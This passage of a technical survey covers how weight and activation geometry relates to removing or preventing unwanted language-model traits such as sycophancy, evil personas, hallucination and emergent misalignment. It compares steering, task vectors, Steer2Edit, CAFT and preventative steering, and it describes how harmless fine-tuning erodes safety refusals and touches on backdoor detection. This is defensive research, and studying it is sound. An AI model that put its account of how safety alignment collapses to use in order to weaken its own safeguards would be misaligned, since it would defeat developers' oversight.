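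Shuttleworth and colleagues give evidence that near-orthogonality also arises in training unrelated to safety and can be harmful. They compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. LoRA training on math, code and chat produced "intruder dimensions", which are strong new singular vectors nearly perpendicular to all the original ones. Full fine-tuning produced almost none. Shrinking the intruder dimensions in a trained model made it predict its pretraining data much better, with little loss of performance on the new task, so these dimensions had been causing forgetting. LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, which fits Mou and colleagues' test results but not their explanation.

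*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be for an intruder dimension to appear, using only the singular values and vectors of the pretrained weights. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the subject of the training data.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Both sets of results can be true, because the studies compare different things. For example, a model's original weights might mainly use one direction, while a refusal adapter adds a second, and later training on math and on harmful answers both change the second. The adapter would then be perpendicular to the original weights' main direction, as Mou and colleagues found, and projecting out the adapter's direction would remove the math learning along with the harmful learning, as Ponkshe and colleagues found.

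Ponkshe and colleagues ask whether a projection can remove harmful learning and keep useful learning, which is the more relevant question for preventing a behavior. Mou and colleagues never trained on harmful data, so their study can't answer it, but they do show that a developer can add refusals with little loss of other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning for all their training, so they can't rule out that safety learned through a small adapter would be easier to isolate. Neither paper includes a combined experiment, which would train a refusal adapter, fine-tune the resulting model on useful and harmful data, and project each update onto the adapter's directions.

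### Is a narrow trait easier to separate?

"Safety" covers many behaviors, from refusing to help with crimes to avoiding insults, and different examples may involve different parts of a model. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used ten datasets of harmful prompts to locate the weights or neurons most important for safety. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components chosen with every dataset by the number chosen with at least one. For one method that selects neurons in Llama 2 7B, the overlap was 0.62, but it fell to 0.16 after they excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests.

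They conclude that current methods can't find a stable safety region. Their criterion is strict, since a component counts as shared only if it appears in all ten selections. With another method, the ratio was 0.29 when each selection contained only 1% of the weights, whereas ten random selections of that size would share almost nothing. Some weights seem to matter for safety in general, but many of them also matter for other tasks.

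The evidence on narrow traits is mixed. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found distinct activation directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and flattering the user. Steering could change each behavior without disrupting the other two. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that its sycophancy direction represented agreement in general. The model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time with casually worded prompts but 5% with neutral ones, so the researchers extracted the direction from casual prompts. Steering against it reduced correct agreement on hard factual questions by 30% with neutral prompts and by 3% with casual ones.

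Together, these results suggest that sycophancy can be separated from other behaviors, even if a particular sycophancy vector also affects them. A developer would need to test a sycophancy vector on cases where the user is right, and with several styles of prompt. Both studies steered models that were already trained, so they don't show whether training would keep the behaviors separate.

Nadaf's results on emergent misalignment are also mixed. The directions he projected out during training partly overlapped with a direction for the model's usual assistant character (average cosine 0.565). When he removed this overlap and repeated the training, misalignment still fell to zero, so preventing it didn't depend on suppressing the assistant direction.

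He then tried to separate a fine-tuned model's tendency to misbehave from its ability to portray a bad character when asked, which a novelist might want to keep. He took the direction for the tendency, subtracted the part it shared with the ability, and edited the remainder out of the weights. The ability declined at least as much as the misbehavior. The test was small, so it doesn't prove that the two are inseparable.

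### Separation at the start of training may not last

Even if useful training initially avoids the directions that matter for safety, it may not continue to. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, point out that the gradient changes as the weights move. If g is the gradient at the start and H is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the weights, then after a short training time t the weights have moved by approximately

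−t·g + (t²/2)·Hg

The gradient term can avoid the safety directions completely even when the curvature term does not. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and only y affects safety. If the loss on the useful task is x + xy, the starting gradient g is (1, 0), so the first step does not change y. But Hg, the Hessian times the gradient, is (0, 1), so y has moved by about 0.005 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2. If the damage to safety is proportional to y², doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large. Springer and colleagues prove more generally that, early in training, the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, provided that curvature links the task to a small set of safety directions.

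Their experiments confirm that safety is sensitive mainly to changes along relatively few weight directions, but don't measure the drift itself. The experiments also scored finished updates by their overlap with these directions. With full fine-tuning, the scores mostly distinguished harmful datasets from benign ones, which is some evidence that sensitivity identifies more specific directions than the alignment update does. However, the score also rises with the size of an update, and it didn't work for LoRA.

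A behavior can also change while its representation in the activations stays intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning preserves a model's internal representation of safety but disrupts the way late MLP layers turn it into refusals. A developer who checked only that the safety directions were still present would miss this disruption.

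## How well does each view remove a behavior after training?

If fine-tuning has taught a model an unwanted behavior, the developer can restore the original weights. This removes the behavior completely, but also removes everything useful the model learned during fine-tuning. Other removal methods try to preserve more of that useful learning. A developer can subtract a trait vector from the activations each time the model runs, or subtract a direction from the weights once. Two recent methods find the direction in activation space and convert it into a permanent change to the weights.

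### Subtracting a direction

Run-time subtraction is steering with the sign reversed. At a chosen layer, the developer replaces every activation h with

h − αv

where v is the trait vector and α is the strength. Take the toy sycophancy vector from earlier, (4, 3), and a strength of 0.5. The average activation for flattering answers, (5, 5), becomes (3, 3.5). But the subtraction also applies when the model is being candid. The average for candid answers, (1, 2), becomes (−1, 0.5), which is further from flattery than either of the candid answers used to build the vector.

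*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) avoids this by training a simple classifier on the activations and steering only the tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of its boundary. This preserved general abilities better than steering every token.

The equivalent in weight space is to subtract a task vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, from the original weights. If the behavior appeared by accident in a useful fine-tune, that run's task vector doesn't help, because subtracting all of it just restores the original weights. The developer needs a separate run that teaches the behavior and little else.

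Subtracting a task vector at greater strength removes more of the target behavior but does increasing damage to other tasks. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* measured this on image classifiers, using task vectors transferred from other models. At a strength of 0.5, subtraction lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At a strength of 1, the drops were 35.2 points on the target and 4.6 and 6.7 on the controls. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 lowered target accuracy by only 8 more points, but lowered accuracy on each control by about 25 more.

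The side effects also depend on how well the task vector isolates its task. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the task vectors for different tasks closer to perpendicular. In one image model, subtracting such a vector lowered accuracy on the target task by a further 10.2 points without hurting the control task. Image classification tasks have fairly separate inputs, though, so the result may not carry over to a trait like sycophancy.

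Contrastive weight steering subtracts a multiple of θ₊ − θ₋, the difference in weights between a model fine-tuned toward the behavior and one fine-tuned toward its opposite.

### Turning a trait vector into a weight edit

Run-time subtraction changes the forward pass, which complicates the optimized software that companies use to serve models. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, avoid this by using the trait vector to decide how to edit individual attention heads and MLP neurons. Write s for the trait vector at the component's output, scaled to length 1. A component with weight matrix W receives the rank-one edit

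ΔW = λskᵀ, where k = Wᵀs / |Wᵀs|

The edit writes only along s. It responds most to the inputs for which the component already wrote most along s. Projecting s out of W would use the same two directions, so the new element is the strength λ, which differs between components. To set it, Sun and colleagues take the component's average input μ and compute g, the cosine between s and the resulting output Wμ. Then

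λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β))

The constant ρ limits the total amount of editing, and β controls how many components the method leaves unedited. With ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, while one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. A developer reverses the sign to suppress a trait.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three kinds of run-time steering. At equal accuracy on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best of them by 9.8% at making models prefer true answers and by 12.2% at shortening their reasoning. The best edits for truthfulness changed a few attention heads. Those for reasoning length changed MLP neurons across many layers, which may explain why steering at a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning.

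The training-free task vectors of Perin and colleagues edit a whole matrix at once, usually the last matrix of an attention component. The method uses the singular values σᵢ and input directions vᵢ of the original matrix W, along with the matrix's average input μ. The edit is

T = sqᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

and the new matrix is W + αT, with α positive to strengthen the trait and negative to suppress it. Perin and colleagues prove three properties:

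- **Norm matching.** T is exactly as large as W, measured by the sum of squared entries. An α of −0.04 therefore changes the matrix by 4% of its size, whatever the layer.
- **Steering.** For the average input, Tμ = (Σ σᵢ|μ·vᵢ|)s. The number in parentheses can't be negative, so adding T pushes the average output toward the trait and subtracting it pushes the output away.
- **Linearity.** The edits for two traits add up to the edit for the sum of their trait vectors. This holds exactly only if both edits use the same μ. In practice each trait has its own μ, so it holds approximately.

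Suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the average input is (1, −2), and s is (0.8, 0.6). The singular values are 3 and 1, and the vᵢ are the two axes. The average input is positive on the first axis and negative on the second, so q = (3, −1). T then has rows (2.4, −0.8) and (1.8, −0.6). Its squared entries sum to 10, the same as W's. Multiplying T by the average input gives (4, 3), which is 5 times s. An edit with α = −0.04 therefore subtracts (0.16, 0.12) from the output.

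The guarantee holds only for the average input. For an input of (0, 1), q·h is −1, so the same edit adds 0.04s to the output and pushes it slightly toward the trait. Subtracting a fixed vector at run time always shifts the output away from the trait.

### Comparing the five methods

Perin and colleagues compared all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their figures for run-time steering and contrastive weight steering come from their own reproductions of other groups' methods. For task vectors, they fine-tuned each model for five epochs on its own trait-showing answers. For contrastive weight steering, they ran two shorter fine-tunes of at most 100 steps, one on trait-showing answers and one on trait-free answers, and multiplied the difference between the two resulting sets of weights by a number between 1 and 20.

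The table gives the trait score from 0 to 100, so lower is better.

| Model and trait | No edit | Run-time steering | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.42 | 58.67 | 8.59 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.53 | 79.13 | 26.02 | 3.26 | 5.31 | 1.85 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.06 | 53.65 | 32.29 | 24.91 | 5.31 | 14.62 |
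| Qwen, evil | 69.85 | 12.77 | 24.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.94 | 38.61 | 33.66 | 0.00 | 34.31 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.72 | 10.88 | 10.48 | 5.79 | 3.69 | 3.14 |

In Llama, every weight edit suppressed the traits much more than steering did. In Qwen, however, steering did better than the task vector on evil and about as well on sycophancy. The training-free weight edits were strong throughout, even though their directions come from activations. How a method applies a direction therefore seems to matter more here than where it finds it.

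The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering. Perin and colleagues chose each method's strength by testing how well it added the trait, taking the strongest effect that kept average coherence at 70 or above, and then reversed the sign to remove it. The best strength for adding a trait may not be the best for removing it. Steering also acted at only one layer, while the training-free edit for evil in Llama covered six. In a separate test that applied both methods at layer 16 with a range of strengths, the training-free edit still gave a better balance between trait score and general knowledge, but that test also measured adding a trait rather than removing one.

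Low trait scores sometimes came with large losses in capability. Contrastive weight steering removed hallucination from Llama, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 77.10% to 0.30%. Removing evil from Qwen lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.54% to 15.69%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by only 4 points in Llama and less than 1 in Qwen. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

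Steer2Edit failed just as badly on hallucination in Qwen. GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.80%, and MMLU accuracy fell to 24.11%, about the same as guessing among four options. The judge rated the edited model's coherence at 0.09 out of 100, so its trait score of 34.31 means little. Among the other methods, plain task vectors lowered GSM8K accuracy by at most 2 points, steering by at most 5, and the training-free edit by at most 6.

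The methods differed more when Perin and colleagues added together each method's three edits for Llama and tested all three traits again. The combined training-free edit reduced evil, hallucination and sycophancy to 0.03, 1.54 and 1.94, with GSM8K accuracy at 79.15%. Adding the three task vectors lowered GSM8K accuracy to 32.90% and left hallucination at 44.71, which is worse than with the hallucination vector alone. However, the combined training-free edit reduced coherence on the sycophancy prompts from 89 to 61.

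### Where the high starting scores came from

The unedited Llama that scores 95.42 for evil is the ordinary released model. Perin and colleagues produced this and the other high scores by giving it system prompts that asked for the trait, like those they used to extract the trait vectors. Without such prompts, it scores 0.00 for evil, 17.03 for hallucination and 3.60 for sycophancy.

The experiment therefore measures whether an edited model resists an instruction to be evil. This test is useful to a developer worried about users giving such instructions. Resisting that instruction is different from removing a behavior that training has put into the weights.

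An edit could pass the test by making the model ignore its system prompt, since a trait vector may partly represent the instruction. Some edits affected traits they did not target. In Llama, the edit against hallucination lowered the evil score from 95.42 to 26.22 and the sycophancy score from 92.06 to 50.57. In Qwen, it lowered the evil score to 0.02, slightly lower than the edit against evil did. But the edit against evil in Llama left the hallucination score at 93.79, so the model with that edit was still following system prompts.

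Perin and colleagues also tested the edits on benchmarks that don't instruct the model to show the trait. The effects there were much smaller:

| Llama, training-free edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy about language-technology research | 95.25% | 92.09% |
| Sycophancy about philosophy | 91.16% | 88.24% |
| Sycophancy about politics | 83.48% | 75.31% |
| Choosing the true answer on TruthfulQA | 37.58% | 39.17% |
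| Choosing the moral action | 50.06% | 55.48% |

All five changes are in the right direction. However, these sycophancy tests measure how often the model agrees with users' stated opinions without being told to flatter, and the edit reduced that by only 3 to 8 points. When the model was explicitly told to flatter, the same edit reduced the score by 77. The scales differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an edit that nearly eliminates a trait when the model is instructed to show it can evidently leave most of that trait in place when the model shows it without instruction.

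### Behaviors learned during fine-tuning

Run-time subtraction has also worked less well against behaviors learned in fine-tuning. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an image-and-text model, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. On ordinary questions about unrelated pictures, its misalignment score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100, counting only the worst of three answers to each question.

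Gulati and Raval averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then subtracted multiples of this vector while the fine-tuned model ran. Subtracting 1.1 times the vector at either layer 20 or layer 25 lowered the score to about 55. Subtracting 1.7 times the vector lowered it to 50.4 at layer 20, but at layer 25 the score went back up to 69.1, probably because such strong steering made the answers less coherent. The best setting undid 29% of the increase. Fine-tuning the model again on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated domain lowered the score to 40.8, which undid 43% of the increase.

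A strength of 1 subtracts the entire average shift at the chosen layer, yet most of the misalignment remained at about that strength. One likely reason is that later layers keep their changed weights and can shift the activations again. The shift also varies between inputs, and a constant vector can't correct for that. Nadaf's run-time projection also removed only part of the misalignment, 36% in a different model.

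Results can be better when the goal is narrower. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that a single honesty direction, extracted from an aligned model, restored honesty in an emergently misaligned one. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because honesty is only one part of what emergent misalignment damages.

Permanent weight edits did no better in Nadaf's experiments. In one, he took the weight updates of three misaligned models and subtracted the part that lay along his persona directions (reckless versus careful speaker). Misalignment fell no more than the narrow trained behavior did. The subtracted part made up only 0.3% of the update.

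In another experiment, he projected the directions out of the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added the persona vector at run time. It took as much of the vector to bring misalignment back as it did in the unedited model. On its own this is unsurprising, because the edit stops layers from writing along the directions but doesn't stop later layers from responding to them. It is more telling that when he extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay within the set of directions he had tried to remove.

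These failures don't rule out all weight edits. All of Nadaf's edits after training used directions taken from activations, and these hardly overlapped with the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. Nadaf also identified these weight directions, but never tried editing them in a finished model.

### Does an edit survive further training?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, or release it for others to fine-tune. Glass and colleagues tested whether an embedded edit lasts through further training, using an edit that made five models answer more briefly. They extracted a direction by contrasting requests for a very brief summary with requests for long answers, and amplified each layer's output along that direction, the reverse of projecting it out. They then trained all the weights further, either on ordinary instruction data for 1,024 steps or by reinforcement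 learning with a reward model.

The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 questions that asked for a brief reply.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
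| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama models stayed as brief as before or became briefer, while Qwen lost 71% of the edit's effect and SOLAR lost all of it. The average loss across models was small, but no individual model showed a small loss. Refusal, the other behavior that Glass and colleagues edited, also partly returned after supervised fine-tuning.

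To see whether training had reversed the edit itself, they compared the edit E with the later weight update U:

fraction reversed = −(U·E) / (E·E)

If the edit changes two weights by (0, 4) and later training changes them by (3, −0.02), the fraction reversed is 0.08/16, or 0.5%, even though the later update is almost as large as the edit. Across 20 runs covering both behaviors, the fraction averaged 0.09% and was never above 0.79%. Training changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but these changes were nearly perpendicular to the ones that would have undone the edit.

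SOLAR's edit was therefore still almost entirely in place when its answers had returned to their original length. A developer who checks only the weights could wrongly conclude that a removed behavior is still gone, so the behavior itself needs testing again after every round of training.

The reason the long answers came back is less certain. Glass and colleagues report that unedited models' answers averaged 95.9 tokens after the same reinforcement learning, so the edit explains most of the brevity there. They give no such figure for supervised fine-tuning, where the instruction data may have lengthened SOLAR's answers and shortened Llama's regardless of the edit.

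Glass and colleagues suspect that when a behavior returns, it no longer depends on the edited direction, so applying the same edit again would not help. They didn't test this. They recommend steering at run time where possible, because a developer can extract a new vector after each fine-tune. This is a practical advantage of working with activations, although run-time steering was the weakest method in most of Perin and colleagues' comparisons.

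### Reverting the weak part of an update

Every method discussed so far requires the developer to know which behavior to remove. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) proposes a repair that needs only the original and fine-tuned weights. They assume that a fine-tuning update consists of a few strong directions that teach the task, plus random noise that damages other abilities. Their method, DG-Hard, keeps the strong directions and reverts the rest.

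For each matrix, the method decomposes ΔW into singular values and directions, sets every singular value below a threshold to zero, and adds the result to the original matrix. For a square matrix, the threshold is 2.858 times the median singular value. If the singular values are 10, 4, 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the median is 1.2 and the threshold is about 3.4, so the method keeps only the first two directions.

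The number comes from random matrix theory. In a large square matrix of pure noise with n rows and standard deviation σ, the singular values don't exceed about 2σ√n. The cutoff that best recovers a signal hidden in such noise is slightly higher, at 2.309σ√n. The method estimates σ from the median singular value because it assumes most singular values are noise.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least 3 points and 55 risen by at least 3. Abro and Tahir compared DG-Hard with WiSE-FT, which takes a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights.

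| | DG-Hard | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Lost performance recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Incidental gains kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy on the trained task kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |

The largest loss was in Qwen, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. DG-Hard recovered 88% of that loss, and WiSE-FT recovered 92%. On a score balancing other abilities against the trained task, DG-Hard did better in six of the seven Qwen fine-tunes, while WiSE-FT did better in four of the seven Llama fine-tunes.

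DG-Hard also reduced some harmful behavior, even though the method includes nothing specific to safety. Training Llama on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, raised its score on a benchmark of harmful answers from 0.048 to 0.140, on a scale from 0 to 1. DG-Hard lowered it to 0.093. The score fell in all three Llama models tested this way, but in Qwen the changes were tiny and two of the three were increases.

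These were accidental side effects of harmless training data, but a behavior that the data teaches consistently may be part of the signal. WeightWatch could detect backdoors from the 20 strongest directions of an update, and DG-Hard would probably keep many of those directions. Fine-tuning on thousands of flattering answers could likewise put sycophancy among the strong directions, so reverting the weak ones would not remove it.

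## How can an activation direction prevent a behavior during training?

A developer who has a trait vector before fine-tuning can use it to change what the model learns, leaving less to remove afterwards. Researchers have tried both adding the unwanted direction to the activations during training (preventative steering) and deleting it (concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT). At deployment, the developer uses the trained weights without the intervention.

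### Adding the unwanted direction

Preventative steering has four steps:

1. Extract a trait vector v from the original model.
2. Choose a layer and a strength ε. During fine-tuning, replace every activation h at that layer's output with h + εv.
3. Train on the data as usual. The vector stays fixed, so training changes only the weights.
4. Remove the vector and deploy the model.

Grant and colleagues added an evil vector after the 20th of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 28 layers, usually with ε = 2, and trained LoRA adapters.

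A one-parameter example, far simpler than any real model, shows why making a model more evil during training could make it less evil afterwards. Suppose the output is w + s, where w is a trainable weight and s is a fixed amount the developer adds. The training data show the trait, which corresponds to a target of 1. With a loss of ½(w + s − 1)², the gradient is w + s − 1, so training moves w until w + s equals 1.

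| Starting w | Added s | Final w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

After training, the developer removes s, leaving w as the output. If s was absent during training, the model has learned the whole trait. With s = 1, the output already matches the target, so there is nothing to learn. With s = 1.5, the output starts too high, so training pushes w below zero. In the last row, the model starts with some of the trait, and training removes it.

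Subtracting an unwanted direction during training should make the model worse, because with s = −1, w would rise to 2. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that fits this prediction. They steered a 7-billion-weight model away from a misaligned persona while fine-tuning all its weights on bad medical advice. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. They ran each condition with only one random seed.

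### Deleting the unwanted direction

CAFT begins by searching for directions that represent the unwanted concept. Riché and colleagues ran the same text through the original model and a copy carrying an adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. They applied principal component analysis to the differences between the two models' activations at three layers and kept the top five components per layer as candidates. A language model then read the 20 passages that activated each component most strongly in each direction and rated how relevant they were to the unwanted concept. The researchers kept components that scored at least 70 out of 100.

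The original version of CAFT compares the model before and after fine-tuning on the task data, so the developer has to fine-tune the model once before the protected run can start. Preventative steering needs only answers that the original model writes.

If the columns of Q are the chosen directions, as perpendicular unit vectors, CAFT replaces each activation during fine-tuning with

h − QQᵀh

The projection removes the activations' component along the concept's direction, so later layers cannot read the concept from this point in the model. Because the projection is part of the model's computation, backpropagation also applies it to the gradient that passes to earlier layers. For the toy sycophancy direction d = (0.8, 0.6), a gradient of (1, 0) becomes (0.36, −0.48), which has no component along d.

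In the one-parameter illustration, blocking the gradient leaves w at its starting value, so a model that starts at 0.3 stays at 0.3. Steering with s = 1 instead moves w back to 0. CAFT also hides any existing trait during training, but the trait can return when the developer removes the projection.

A real model has many directions besides d. The training answers still show the unwanted trait, so the model can reduce its loss by learning to produce the trait without using d. Preventative steering instead supplies the trait, which can leave less for the weights to learn. But the model can't always easily find another way to produce the trait. Nadaf's projection during training deleted directions from the activations in the same way and reduced broad misalignment to zero. Results for CAFT vary, and on average it did not reach the best trade-offs in Riché and colleagues' comparisons.

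### Calibrating the defenses on a harmless trait

Grant and colleagues studied how preventative steering works in the most detail, by comparing it with inoculation prompting. For inoculation prompting, they drew a prompt at random from a small bank of requests for evil answers and placed it before the user's first message in each training example. Smaller banks protect more strongly, so the number of prompts controls the strength of protection, as ε does in steering.

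To choose comparable strengths, they used the test from the first section, in which the model trains on evil answers written in capital letters. They picked the smallest bank that preserved at least half of the capitals (three prompts), then the steering strength that came closest to it (ε = 2). The table shows a range of strengths on a second set of questions, so its scores differ slightly from those in the first section.

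| Defense during training | Evil score (0–100) | Uppercase text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

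Weak steering was fairly selective. At ε = 1.5, it halved the evil score and preserved about four fifths of the capitals. Inoculation with five prompts preserved a similar share of the capitals but left the evil score at 61.5. At strengths that brought the evil score close to zero, both methods also blocked most of the capitals. A developer who wants near-complete protection may therefore lose much of what the model was supposed to learn from the data.

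How much an inoculation prompt also blocks behaviors it doesn't ask for depends heavily on the training recipe. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen on translated Spanish answers in capital letters, using a prompt that asked only for Spanish. When they computed the loss on all tokens, including the prompt, the model learned 35% as much capitalization as it did without the prompt. With the loss computed only on the answers, it learned 92% as much. When the model had written the Spanish answers itself, the prompt blocked more of the capitalization, even with a recipe that had been highly selective on the translations.

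### Would any vector work?

In Grant and colleagues' tests, most unrelated vectors and prompts protected the model less well than the ones used in the defense. This suggests that the defense does not work merely as a cue, with the model learning to be evil only when the vector or prompt is present. If it did, an unrelated vector or prompt should protect the model equally well. The random vector mentioned earlier gave almost no protection, and a sycophancy vector of the same length left 95% of the evil score that undefended training produced. Prompts stating random facts left 97%, and prompts asking for neutral answers left 95%.

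Sycophancy prompts were an exception. They left 66% of the evil score on average, and the final score ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the prompt. In another test, the training answers were both evil and capitalized, and a single prompt that asked only for capital letters left just 18% of the evil score. Some of the protection from inoculation prompting therefore seems to come from the model associating everything unusual in the data with the prompt.

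Preventative steering also depends partly on context. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with the same short system prompt. When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 after preventative steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation prompting. Without a defense, the score fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the evil that remained after either defense depended on the system prompt used in training, so a developer who tests with a different one could overestimate the protection.

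### Removing a trait the model already has

In the illustration, the final w depends on s but not on where w started. Grant and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in a real model. They fine-tuned Qwen on evil answers until it scored 91.7, then trained it on the same answers again with steering. Compared with repeating the training undefended, steering lowered the final score by 8.9 points at ε = 0.5, 61.0 at ε = 2 and 88.4 at ε = 9. At each strength they also tested on the original model, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the reduction there.

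Inoculation prompting lowered this model's score by at most 1.6 points, regardless of how many prompts were used. It worked better on a milder starting model that scored 34.3. Further training without a defense lowered that model's score to 30.3, while training with a single fixed prompt lowered it to 25.5 on average. Preventative steering with ε = 2 lowered it to 2.1.

Grant and colleagues suggest that inoculation prompting works by raising the probability the model assigns to evil answers. A model that already writes evil answers assigns them a high probability, so the prompt changes little. Steering changes the model's activations directly. It also reduced learned pirate speech from 87.9 to 12.9 and capitalization from 97.8 to 25.1, but it did not reduce hallucination.

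### The gradient along the trait vector

To see this push, Grant and colleagues measured the gradient with respect to the activations at the steered layer. For each token they computed

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

where L is the loss and v is the evil vector. The minus sign gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would lower the loss. A positive C means that training pushes toward evil, and a negative C means that it pushes away. The table gives averages over 200 evil training examples, before any training.

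| Present while the model processes the example | Average C |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.0122 |
| Evil vector, ε = 2 | −0.0214 |
| Evil prompts, average of three | 0.0023 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 |

The illustration has the same pattern. At w = 0, the push on w is 1 without s, 0 with s = 1, and −0.5 with s = 1.5. Preventative steering reverses the push, as in the s = 1.5 case, while inoculation prompting nearly cancels it, which is close to the s = 1 case.

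Adding any vector during training, even a random one, creates some push against that vector. With the evil vector, this push counters the data's push toward the trait. Adding a random vector doesn't prevent anything because the data weren't pushing the model in that direction.

The changes in the trained models are consistent with these measurements. With no vector or prompt present, the activations had moved, relative to the original model, 5.7 units toward evil after undefended training, 2.2 units toward evil after inoculation prompting, and 7.0 units away from evil after preventative steering. With the vector present, the push away from evil also weakened during training, from −0.0226 to −0.0040, much as the push in the illustration disappears once w reaches −0.5.

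Training changes activations only by changing weights, so the gradient at an activation does not fully determine how that activation will move. To measure the movement, Grant and colleagues took one step of plain gradient descent on each of 100 evil examples and measured the activations again without the steering vector. For every example, a step taken with steering moved the layer 20 activations less toward evil than an undefended step did.

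The reversal appeared for five traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for evil in three other models, but it was not universal. For sycophancy, the data already pushed very slightly away from the trait vector without a defense, and steering strengthened that push. For a seventh trait, answering in Spanish, steering at ε = 2 blocked the behavior completely without reversing the gradient, although somewhat lower and higher strengths did reverse it.

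### Forcing the gradient to change

To test whether the reversed gradient causes the protection, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient directly during one epoch (one pass through the data), at every layer and token. They either removed the part of the push −∂L/∂h along the evil vector, forced that part to point away from evil, or forced it to point toward evil. For example, if the evil direction is d = (0.8, 0.6), a push of (1, 0) has a part of size 0.8 along d. Removing that part leaves (0.36, −0.48), and reversing it to point away from evil gives (−0.28, −0.96).

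The table gives evil scores after training on evil answers. The defended scores in the first column are lower than those above because the earlier runs lasted three epochs.

| Defense | Gradient unchanged | Part along evil removed | Forced away from evil | Forced toward evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |

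Forcing this part of the gradient to push the model away from evil prevented the trait without any other defense, so its sign can affect what the model learns. Forcing it to push toward evil produced a score of 97.7 even when the training answers contained nothing evil. Forcing the sign along a random direction had almost no effect on undefended training.

These interventions are much too crude to use as defenses. Forcing a push toward evil during training on evil answers reduced coherence from 89.4 to 31.0. Forcing a push away from evil for three epochs instead of one left the model incoherent, because the same push at every step drove the activations further along the direction. Ordinary preventative steering doesn't do this at moderate strengths, since its push fades as the weights adjust, but it also destroyed coherence at strengths of 100 or more.

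Removing the part of the gradient along the evil vector had little effect compared with undefended training, although in the illustration blocking the gradient would have prevented all learning. One reason is that the same weights affect activations along many directions. Suppose the first number of an activation represents the trait, and training pushes the activation by (1, 1). Removing the trait component leaves (0, 1). If the weight changes that raise the second number by 1 also raise the first by 0.5, the activation still moves toward the trait. The model could also learn to give evil answers through activations that the evil vector does not capture.

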